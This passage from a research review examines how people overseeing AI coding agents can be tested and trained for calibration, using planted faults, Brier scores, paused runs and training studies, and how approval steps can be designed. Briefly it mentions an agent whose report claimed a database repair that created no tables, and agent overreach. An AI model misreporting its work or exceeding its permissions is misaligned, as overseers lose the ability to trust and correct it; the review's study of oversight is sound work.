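Doubling the length of a test with a consistency of 0.7 therefore raises its consistency to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82, and doubling the length again raises it to 0.90. The test also became less informative as officers improved. In the first half-year, 93 artificial threats were enough for a consistency of 0.7, but in the last half-year it took 189, because most officers were detecting nearly everything and their scores hardly differed. Some officers may have learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

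Officers who detected more of the artificial threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the artificial threats. In an earlier study, officers considered about a third of the artificial images unrealistic. An officer who detects 90% of the artificial threats should therefore not expect to find 90% of real ones. Similarly, telling an overseer her score on planted faults could make her overconfident if those faults are too obvious.

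Airports solve only part of the problem, because they don't ask officers how well they think they are doing. The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would have got a perfect score. The overseer therefore needs to review sound work as well as faulty work. Certifying that work is sound takes a lot of effort, because it may contain a real fault that nobody has found. If the overseer finds that fault, the examiner could wrongly mark it as a false alarm.

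### Pausing a live run

An examiner can test whether the overseer is following the current run by pausing the run at a random moment and hiding the trace, much as researchers do with pilots in simulators. The examiner then asks which files the agent has changed, whether the tests have run and what the agent will do next. The overseer gives a probability with each answer, and the examiner compares the answers with the log.

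Each pause takes only a minute or two, but it interrupts real work, and some tasks can't wait because a web page may expire or a colleague may change a shared file. The pauses must also come at random. If they come only after something has gone wrong, she will learn to assume that a run without pauses is safe, and her scores will cover only the difficult moments.

This method can overstate how well she normally understands the agent, because someone who expects questions about changed files will start watching the files. It can also underrate an overseer who ignores the agent until it finishes and then reviews the result thoroughly, since she will answer badly even though she is doing her job. The method is most useful where the overseer has to intervene during the run, for example to stop an agent from sending a payment.

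### Turning the answers into numbers

Let *c* be the overseer's confidence in a judgement, written as a number between 0 and 1, and let *o* be 1 if the judgement proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Over *N* judgements, her overestimation is her mean confidence minus her accuracy:

gap = (1/*N*) Σ*c* − (1/*N*) Σ*o*.

Suppose she predicts the agent's next action in 50 runs, with these results.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy |
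|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The overseer's mean confidence is (30 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.60)/50 = 0.78 and her accuracy is 0.60, so she overestimates her accuracy by 18 percentage points.

The gap is easy to understand, but too much confidence on some judgements can cancel out too little on others. The Brier score avoids this by squaring each error before averaging:

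Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*c* − *o*)².

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some authors, including Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add up the errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score when there are two.) Saying 90% and being wrong costs 0.81, while saying 60% and being wrong costs only 0.36. In the example, the score is

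(18 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36)/50 = 0.294.

An overseer also gets her best expected Brier score only by stating the probability she believes (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013). If she thinks she has a 60% chance of being right, her expected score is 0.24 if she says 60% and a worse 0.33 if she says 90%.

#### Splitting the score

To see where a score comes from, the examiner groups the judgements by stated confidence. For each group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all the judgements, *c*ₖ the stated confidence and *a*ₖ the accuracy. Let *a* be the overall accuracy. Then

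Brier score = Σ*w*ₖ(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ*w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The first term, reliability, measures how far her stated confidence is from her accuracy in each group. Despite its name, a larger value is worse, and zero means she is perfectly calibrated. The second term, resolution, measures discrimination by how much her accuracy differs between the groups. A larger value is better, so the formula subtracts it. The last term, uncertainty, is the score she would get by always stating her overall accuracy as her confidence.

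In the example, the terms are

reliability = 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.054

resolution = 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0

uncertainty = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24,

and 0.054 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.294. Her confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance, because she is right 60% of the time whether she says 90% or 60%. She would have done better, with a score of 0.24, by saying 60% every time.

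Lowering all her figures by 18 points would remove the gap, but she would still score 0.262, because the differences between her answers carry no information. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) interprets a stated probability as how often the predicted event has happened when the person gave that probability. By that standard, her "90%" and her "60%" both mean 60%, so her company should treat them alike.

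An overseer can get credit for resolution even if she is right more often when she says 60% than when she says 90%, so the examiner should check which way the difference runs. The uncertainty term also changes with the overseer's skill, because it depends on how often she is right, whereas in weather forecasting it depends only on the weather. To compare two reviewers, it is better to score the probability they give that each piece of work is faulty, because the uncertainty term is then the same for both if they review the same pieces.

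Reviewers with identical scores can still differ in how useful their judgements are. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example from medical images that also applies to faults in an agent's work. One reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 0% for a sixth of the work, 50% for two-thirds and 100% for the last sixth. Another puts it at 21% for half and 79% for the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, with the same resolution. If catching a fault does three times as much good as a needless recheck does harm, the first reviewer's judgements are slightly more useful (0.292 against 0.269 on the paper's measure of value). If the good and harm are equal, the second reviewer's are much more useful (0.144 against 0.083). So a company should decide how much each kind of mistake matters before ranking its reviewers.

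#### How much 50 runs can show

The overseer was right in 30 of 50 runs, but another 50 would probably give a different number. The standard error of her accuracy, which measures this variation, is

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*) = √(0.60 × 0.40/50) ≈ 0.069.

The 95% interval for her accuracy, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is 46% to 74%. Her mean confidence is 78%, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points. She probably does overestimate herself, but that range is too wide to tell whether the problem is trivial or serious. Halving the margin of error would take 200 runs. The runs also have to be separate, because ten predictions about the same run partly test the same thing.

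There is even less evidence about her discrimination. She was equally accurate in both groups, but the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points either way, so she might well be more accurate when she says 90%, and these runs would not have revealed it.

Small samples also distort the split. According to *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, the standard calculation tends to overestimate the reliability term, making people look worse calibrated than they are. In the example, chance adds about 0.005 to this term for each level of confidence the overseer uses. With two levels that is 0.01 of her 0.054, but if she had spread the same 50 predictions over ten levels, it would be nearly 0.05. Offering her four or five levels is therefore better than letting her choose any percentage. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration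 often takes 100 or more trials.

### How the choice of questions can create overconfidence

As with Moore and Healy's quizzes, an examiner can make people look overconfident by choosing hard questions. Suppose half of an agent's runs are easy to predict and half are hard, and the overseer can't tell which are which. She predicts 90% of the easy runs correctly and 50% of the hard ones, so she gives 70% confidence in every prediction. Over all the runs, she is perfectly calibrated. But an examiner who tests her only on the hard runs will find her overconfident by 20 points, and one who tests her only on the easy runs will find her underconfident by 20 points.

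In a clinical simulation described in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, nurses were also overconfident in hard judgements and underconfident in easy ones. They were worse at telling their correct judgements from incorrect ones when the task was hard.

Before seeing any explanation, volunteers in Hong and Roth's study predicted the model correctly 82% of the time when the modified question changed only a word like "all" to "some". They were right 36% of the time when the question overturned an assumption, for example by replacing the king of France with a president. Someone with these accuracy rates who reported 65% confidence on every question would have seemed 17 points underconfident on the first kind and 29 points overconfident on the second.

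The examiner can draw items at random from the overseer's own recent work, but faults may be rare there. If 2% of the agent's work is faulty, 100 random pieces contain about two faults, which is too few to measure anything. The examiner then has to add more faulty pieces, which changes how the overseer's confidence should be interpreted.

Suppose she accepts 95% of sound work and catches 60% of faulty work. In ordinary use, with 2% faulty, she is right

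0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 94%

of the time. In a test where half the work is faulty, she is right only 77.5% of the time. If she goes into the test with the 94% confidence that suits her normal work, she will look overconfident by more than 16 points, although she has judged her usual accuracy correctly. She also misses 40% of the faults, which her excellent overall accuracy conceals. So the examiner should tell her roughly how much of the test is faulty, and should also ask how many of every ten faulty pieces she thinks she catches. That second number doesn't depend on how common faults are, and it is the one that matters most.

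Adding only a few planted faults to ordinary work would keep the conditions realistic, which matters because people are less likely to notice things they rarely see, but it would be slow. At the airport, about 2.9% of bags contained an artificial threat, and an officer saw an average of 345 of them in half a year, which implies roughly 12,000 bags. If 3% of changes contained planted faults, a developer who reviewed 20 changes a day would need about eight months to see 100 of the faults. Even if she caught all of the first 20, she could still be missing up to 14% of such faults.

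#### Scales, mixtures and updates

The examiner should ask overseers for their confidence as a percentage, not a rating out of 5, to be able to subtract their accuracy from it. Percentages take some practice, and overseers who find them awkward can instead say how many of their last 20 verdicts they expect to be right.

Pooling all the tests into one score can also mislead. Merkle and Hartman explain that the usual split of the Brier score assumes questions of a single kind. Suppose an overseer is better at finding faults than at predicting actions, and says 80% for every fault and 60% for every action. Pooling the two tests would give her credit for resolution because she knows which test is easier, even if she can't tell which of her individual verdicts are wrong.

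Comparing overseers is harder still, because if they differ in skill, that may account for part of any difference in their apparent self-knowledge. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that every current measure of how well people judge their own accuracy depends on how good they are at the task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examined 17 such measures and found none that was best by every criterion.

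All these scores go out of date when the agent changes, because what an overseer knows about the old version may not hold for the new one. Her score on planted faults may last longer, since a missing refund looks the same whoever wrote the code, but a new model may make mistakes that aren't in the collection. At the developer's pace of eight months for 100 planted faults, the company could replace the model several times before it finished testing her. Testing her in a few concentrated sessions is less realistic, but the results would apply to the agent she is using.

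### A practical combination

Planted faults should form the core of the assessment, because they test the decision an overseer actually makes. As a reasonable start, she could review 100 pieces of work over several sessions, half of them faulty, giving the probability that each verdict is right and estimating how many faults she caught. If she caught 30 of the 50 faults, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the test could reveal a large overestimate but not a small one. The faults should come from mistakes the agent has made. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends a large collection of threats that resemble the items officers need to find.

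The company should then add about 50 predictions, including some about runs with one thing changed, to help locate the error. An overseer who predicts the agent well but overrates how many faults she catches probably needs better ways of checking its work. One who catches most faults but is confidently wrong about the agent's next action may be able to review finished code safely, but not approve actions as they happen. Ten minutes of reflecting on explanations beforehand can suggest which behaviours to ask about. Pausing live runs is worth the disruption only for people who have to intervene. After each update, the overseer could repeat about 20 of the predictions with the new agent, which is too few to measure her calibration again but enough to show whether she now badly misunderstands the agent.

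Nobody appears to have tried this combination on people who oversee AI agents, so the numbers are a guess based on sampling error and airport screening. The combination also can't show how an overseer behaves when she is busy and doesn't expect a test. Buser and colleagues make a related point about airports, where they say covert tests remain necessary because officers who see threats only as artificial images may assume a bag is safe once the machine confirms that it hasn't added one. Planted faults are also limited to kinds that someone has already thought of, so an overseer could judge perfectly how well she finds those and still not know how many others she misses.

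## Does calibration training work, and would it carry over to overseeing agents?

Calibration training tries to close the gap between how sure people are of their judgements and how often they are right. The trainee makes many judgements, says how likely each one is to be right, and then sees how her confidence compared with her results. If an overseer was right in only 70% of the cases where she said 90%, she learns to say about 70% when she feels that sure.

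In experiments, calibration training often makes people less overconfident within a few sessions. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell which of their judgements are wrong, and the drop in overconfidence doesn't always carry over to other tasks.

### Practice and feedback

In the classic experiments, reported in *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

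The type of feedback can matter a lot. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Telling people only what had happened had very little effect. Others received calibration feedback, which compares the probabilities a person gave with how often the events occurred. Their calibration improved, but in a single step between the second and third sessions, and they began to use fewer different probabilities. The sudden improvement suggests that people adopted a simple rule, such as taking ten points off every answer, rather than gradually learning to judge each case better.

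Results from other studies are mixed on how much people learn from outcomes alone. In a stock-price experiment by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), calibration improved with every type of feedback, including simple outcomes. In Baranski and Petrusic's difficult perceptual tasks, however, feedback after every answer improved people's discrimination but not their calibration. People who see only outcomes have to work out for themselves how often they were right at each level of confidence, which is hard to do in one's head.

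Calibration and discrimination may need different training. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) gave some people feedback on their own performance and taught others about the subject they were judging. The feedback reduced overconfidence. The teaching improved discrimination but also made people more overconfident. Similarly, an overseer who takes a course on the typical mistakes of coding agents might get better at spotting them but also overestimate how many she spots.

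### Better judgement or just lower confidence?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the people they had trained, between three months and a year after the training. *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (1980) compares these 15 with 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were psychologists and research assistants who knew the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people, and gave the probability that each answer was right.

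Half of the questions were easy because the two numbers were far apart, and half were hard because they were close. To measure how well people adjusted to this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff calculated

sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard questions) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard questions).

A person who adjusts perfectly scores 1, and a person who is equally confident on both kinds of question scores 0.

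| Group | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.37 |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.60 |

The trained people were no longer overconfident on average, so the training seems to have had a lasting effect. But they adjusted to difficulty no better than the untrained people did. Across all three groups, accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. A person with a sensitivity of 0.30 would be only about 7 points more confident on the easy questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the trained group may have been lucky that this test was about as hard as the ones they had practised on.

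All eight experts were underconfident, apparently because they were so determined to avoid overconfidence, but they adjusted their confidence better to difficulty. The sample was small, however, and nobody had measured their calibration before they began to study the subject.

Kelly and Mandel's more recent study, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a similar general drop in confidence. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course gave feedback and taught two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", you choose between winning $1,000 if your answer is right and winning it on a spin of a wheel whose chance of paying out equals your stated confidence. If you prefer the wheel, your stated confidence is too high. In the "premortem", you assume your answer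 is wrong and think of reasons why.

The analysts answered two kinds of question about the populations of cities. When they had to give a range they were 90% sure contained the right number, they were overconfident before the course and much better calibrated after it. When they had to say whether a statement was true, they were underconfident before the course and even more underconfident after it. The correlation between their improvements on the two tasks was close to zero. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less confident, whether or not they had been too confident before.

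The study had no comparison group that took the tests twice without the course, so some of the change may have other causes. But practice alone would not obviously push people who were already too modest further from the truth. If the analysts had answered only the questions about ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success.

### Weather forecasters and a forecasting tournament

Weather forecasters with years of practice in giving probabilities are well calibrated, while most other people are not, according to *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips. Forecasters' work is close to ideal calibration training. A forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. She can also check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days for which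 she forecast 30%. Kelly and Mandel note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who also find out quickly whether they were right, are well calibrated too.

People can also be well calibrated about much less regular events. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events, such as who would win an election in Taiwan, made by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training at the start of the year.

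The training taught people how to think in probabilities, avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution, and consider how often similar events had happened before. It also included a short test with feedback on their confidence. Everyone received scores as the questions closed. The average results follow, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
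|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the effect lasted for the whole forecasting year. This is the strongest evidence that a short course can have a lasting benefit, because people were randomly assigned to groups and forecast real events. Most of the gain came from lower confidence, although accuracy also rose slightly. Among people in teams, the difference between trained and untrained forecasters was not statistically reliable.

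The effect was also small in absolute terms. The untrained forecasters were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with 9 in a review of earlier studies. They were unusually well educated, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts. An overseer who is 15 points overconfident has more room to improve, but we can't tell from these results whether an hour of training would help her.

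Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those in their first year, which casts some doubt on the idea that regular feedback makes people well calibrated. Moore and colleagues still suspect that feedback mattered, but they can't say which parts of the training or the tournament helped. Events that forecasters called certain happened 84% of the time, less often than events they gave a 95% chance, which happened 90% of the time.

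### Correcting people's confidence when an AI advises them

Researchers have tried similar training with people who get advice from an AI system. The earlier experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used simple advisers that gave one answer at a time. In those experiments, however, researchers did measure whether better self-knowledge led to better decisions.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions, saw an AI's answer, and then decided whether to change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After each set of six, people estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly.

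Between the two sets, half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained why their wrong answers were wrong. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He et al. credit the tutorial for this improvement. However, they had picked out people whose first estimates were wrong, and some of those people would have estimated more accurately the second time by chance alone.

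The same problem affects their most surprising result. After the tutorial, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, though the rise was not statistically reliable. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But people who get unusually lucky on the first set are more likely to underestimate their score, and they tend to do worse on the next set even without a tutorial. The fairer comparison, between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not, showed no reliable difference in accuracy or in how well people used the AI's advice.

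*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of correcting people's confidence in their own predictions: asking them to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to think of each prediction as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering why they might be wrong and getting calibration feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. People found considering why they might be wrong more demanding and liked it less.

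When Ma and colleagues then added an AI adviser, people whose confidence had been corrected rejected fewer of its correct suggestions and performed better overall, but they accepted just as many of its wrong ones. This is discouraging for oversight, where approving faulty work is usually the more serious mistake. Perhaps people who learn that they are less reliable than they thought defer more to the AI, which helps only when the AI is right.

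#### Learning from an AI's own uncertainty

A 2026 experiment used an AI to train people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged how likely each was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new pictures without help.

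One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the AI's verdicts. In the final test, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than at the start. Its calibration error, the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups became about three points more accurate.

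The people who improved had copied the AI's general caution without learning which cells to be cautious about. The other two groups remained very overconfident even though they had seen 100 correct answers at the start. This is further evidence that people learn calibration poorly from outcomes alone. The final test took place in the same session, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

An AI's confidence can also make people less well calibrated. In a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the confidence of the AI they worked with. Most of them were overconfident to begin with, and their calibration got worse. The confidence of an overseer who regularly reads reports from an agent that always sounds sure may drift in the same way.

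### Does exposing an illusion change what people do?

Calibration training is useful to a company only if overseers act differently afterwards, and research on political views suggests they might not. Fernbach and colleagues found that people's views became more moderate after they tried to explain a policy, but Crawford and Ruscio could not reproduce this shift.

The comparison with oversight is loose, because people can reasonably support a policy for its values regardless of how well they understand it, but an overseer has no such reason to approve code. Still, an overseer who learns that she understands an agent poorly may not know what to check. If she can't think of a better test than the one she already runs, she may approve the same work with more doubts.

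People can also change what they do without becoming less confident. In the coding study with silent defects, programmers fixed many more of the defects after seeing their results, but their confidence hardly changed. Anyone who evaluates training for overseers therefore has to measure both confidence and behavior.

### Would the training carry over to oversight?

Weather forecasters make frequent judgements, learn the outcomes quickly and with certainty, predict a fairly stable system, and practise on the task they are paid to do. Overseers of AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others.

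People who oversee agents make plenty of judgements. A developer who reviews 20 changes a day makes about 100 in a week, nearly twice as many as Benson and Önkal's participants made in a session. But she normally just approves or rejects each change without recording how sure she is, so she can't learn from her past confidence. Asking her to state her confidence as a percentage with each verdict would create that record with little extra effort.

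She also practises on the real task whenever she works, which a course based on city populations or trivia would not let her do. The intelligence analysts' improvement did not carry over even between two kinds of question about city populations, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to reading an agent's trace.

Incomplete feedback on outcomes is a bigger problem. Suppose an overseer approves 100 changes and ten are faulty. Three cause visible errors, and the other seven are silent defects that nobody reports. Her record will show 97 correct approvals, but only 90 were correct. If she adjusts her confidence to that record, she will become 7 points overconfident while believing she is perfectly calibrated, and more practice of this kind would only make her more certain of her calibration.

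A theoretical result in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) supports the same conclusion. People who know the outcome of every earlier event can always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, they can expect it only if they see the events as independent, so that knowing one outcome wouldn't help them predict the next. An agent's mistakes are rarely independent. If it ignored refunds in one billing function, it is more likely to ignore them in another. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced.

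Quick feedback may matter less than definite feedback. Questions in the forecasting tournament stayed open for an average of 114 days, but each had clear rules for deciding the answer. A company could wait weeks to find out whether an approved change was sound, as long as someone eventually checked it properly.

Agents also follow less stable patterns than the weather does, because a company may replace the model before an overseer has learned how far to trust her predictions about it.

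An overseer is therefore unlikely to become well calibrated about silent defects through ordinary work, however long she does it. Recorded runs could give her the feedback that ordinary work lacks, because other people can establish the outcomes beforehand and every run can come from the agent she now oversees.

### A proposed training schedule

The schedule below is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested on people who oversee agents. It uses 200 pieces of finished work from recorded runs, and half the pieces have a known fault. In each of four sessions, the overseer reviews 50 new pieces with her usual tools and states how confident she is in each verdict, as she would in a test with planted faults.

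| Session | When | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First week | Only at the end: her confidence against her accuracy, and every fault she missed |
| 2 | Second week | The outcome after each piece, and her calibration at the end |
| 3 | Third week | The same as in session 2 |
| 4 | Two months later | None until she has finished |

Three sessions with feedback should be enough, because people in the earlier experiments made nearly all their improvement in the first round or two. When the overseer misses a fault, she should also see a check that would have exposed it, such as a charge followed by an equal refund. Stone and Opel's results suggest that feedback on her record will mainly correct her confidence, and that she needs to learn about the faults themselves to get better at telling good work from bad.

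Every session should mix easy and hard pieces, and she should see her results for each separately. Otherwise she may learn a level of confidence that suits only one level of difficulty, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees may have done. The last session should include some kinds of fault that the earlier ones left out, to show whether she has learned to look for problems or only to recognise the examples. Before she returns to normal work, she should also learn how often faults occur there, since confidence that suits a test in which 50% of the work is faulty will be wrong where only 2% is.

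Working through 200 pieces of an AI system's work would take each overseer between two and five working days, since people in the 2026 experiments spent roughly 4 to 11 minutes on each piece, and preparing the pieces would take more work. A company should therefore try the schedule on a few overseers first. It should give a comparison group the same pieces without feedback until the end, because practice alone may account for some of the improvement. One person's results from 50 pieces are too uncertain to show whether the training worked, so the company would have to combine several overseers' results.

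#### The risk of lower confidence alone

If such training fails, it will probably be because overseers lower all their confidence ratings but find no more faults. The overseer who was 90% sure and 75% accurate might learn to say 75% every time. Her employer would then know how much to rely on her, but she would approve the same faulty work as before.

Training could also make her reject more work, both faulty and sound. Suppose she caught 60% of faulty work and accepted 95% of sound work before training, and catches 70% and accepts 80% after it. In 1,000 pieces of ordinary work, 20 of them faulty, she would catch 14 faults instead of 12 but wrongly reject 196 sound pieces instead of 49. Catching two more faults might be worth 147 extra false alarms for software that controls a medical device, but probably not for a company's internal website.

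To detect either problem, the company should compare her first and last sessions on four measures: how much she overestimates herself, the share of faults she catches, the share of sound work she rejects, and whether she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. If only the first improves, she has learned to judge her reviewing more accurately but not to review better, and the company will have to find the missed faults another way.

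## How can the job of oversight be designed so that it relies less on the overseer's confidence?

A company can require overseers to show that they understand a change before it accepts their approval, for example by having them explain what the change does. It can also limit the harm from a mistaken approval, for example by letting an agent edit only a copy of a database. Researchers have tried few of these measures on people who oversee agents. Most of the trials measured whether people accepted faulty work, which is the relevant outcome because the aim is to make oversight safer even if the overseer's confidence stays wrong.

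### Making people think before they approve

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they have to think before they see or accept an AI system's advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary ways of explaining an AI's advice, in an experiment with 199 people. People followed wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. The designs also gave more benefit to people who enjoy effortful thinking, although those people may need them least.

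A gentler version gives people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on incorrect suggestions. But these tasks were short and had clear answers, and de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods within a single session. An overseer may respond differently to the same method after several months.

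#### A question before approval

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest trial to a comprehension question before approval. They had 214 people review five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed. A second group chose the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

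People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than these results support.

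A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It puts the odds of an accurate verdict after the assumptions question at 0.45 times the odds with no question. But it also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people doing better on faulty plans than on sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results. The most likely explanation is that the analysis estimated the odds of a wrong verdict and the paper reported them as the odds of an accurate one. If so, the assumptions question did work better than no question, but the published results don't settle this.

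Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, even though those who answered it did worst. A company therefore shouldn't choose between such questions by asking its overseers which they prefer.

None of these questions had a right answer, so they prompted people to think without testing what they understood. A test before each approval would need new questions for every change, which a language model could probably write. Balepur and colleagues used one to write questions about students' own code, and at least 98% of the recall and code-identification questions passed their validity checks. No published trial appears to show whether people who have to pass such a test approve fewer faults.

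Passing such a test may not show that an overseer understands the agent's work. In the database repair, a natural question would have been when the program creates its missing tables. An overseer who had read the agent's report could have answered "at start-up", passed the test and approved a repair that created no tables. Questions about what the agent meant to do will miss faults in how it did it. An overseer could also pass by asking the agent for the answer.

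*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for AI developers. Independent auditors would choose important pieces of work, each perhaps the product of hundreds of agent runs, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. The result could delay further work, though the team could appeal. The proposed audits would take less effort than questioning staff before every approval, and staff might take more care to understand their work knowing they could be audited.

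#### Naming the check

An approval form could instead ask the overseer which check would expose a likely fault and what happened when she ran it. This addresses the most common failure in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, testing nothing specific to the task. When programmers examined a specific risk, they fixed the silent defect in 26 of 40 tasks. If requiring an answer had led programmers to fix the defect at the same rate in the 29 tasks that failed without a specific test, the overall share fixed would have risen from 39% to about 66%.

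That estimate is probably too high, because people who look for a risk without being asked may be better programmers. Some would also name the wrong risk, as five participants did. The statement takes little time to write, but an overseer can complete the form by writing "ran the tests" every time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes attentional gates, which depend on a person noticing something, from mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds. A box on a form is an attentional gate. It would become partly mechanical if the software ran the named check on a deliberately broken copy of the code and refused approval unless the check failed. A test with a charge and an equal refund would pass because it fails on code that ignores refunds, but the supplied example would not. Nobody appears to have tried this with overseers, and someone would still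 have to decide how to break the copy.

### Helping to write the plan

An overseer might understand an agent's plan better if she helped to write it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an early agent that did everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried the plan out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

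Taking part did not help people judge which plans to trust. In all four groups, their trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. Trusting every plan would have given about the same result, since three of the six original plans were good and three were flawed. People did trust most of the plans, so their trust was appropriate in 75% to 97% of cases for the good plans but only 3% to 27% for the flawed ones, depending on the group.

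Editing often made good plans worse. Plans that had scored a perfect 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 on average. But taking part let people fix some mistakes. In one task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't.

Being involved in both stages also increased people's workload, and He and colleagues report that involvement made people less confident in their decisions. The agent is out of date, so its success rates are weak evidence about how well current agents perform. The finding about trust is still relevant because developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also relied on plausible plans. Letting an overseer edit a plan is worthwhile when she can recognise a flaw, but the fact that she edited it is not evidence that she understands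 it.

### Rules written in advance

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a message. If overseers grow careless with these requests, it might be safer to have them set rules beforehand, while they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry.

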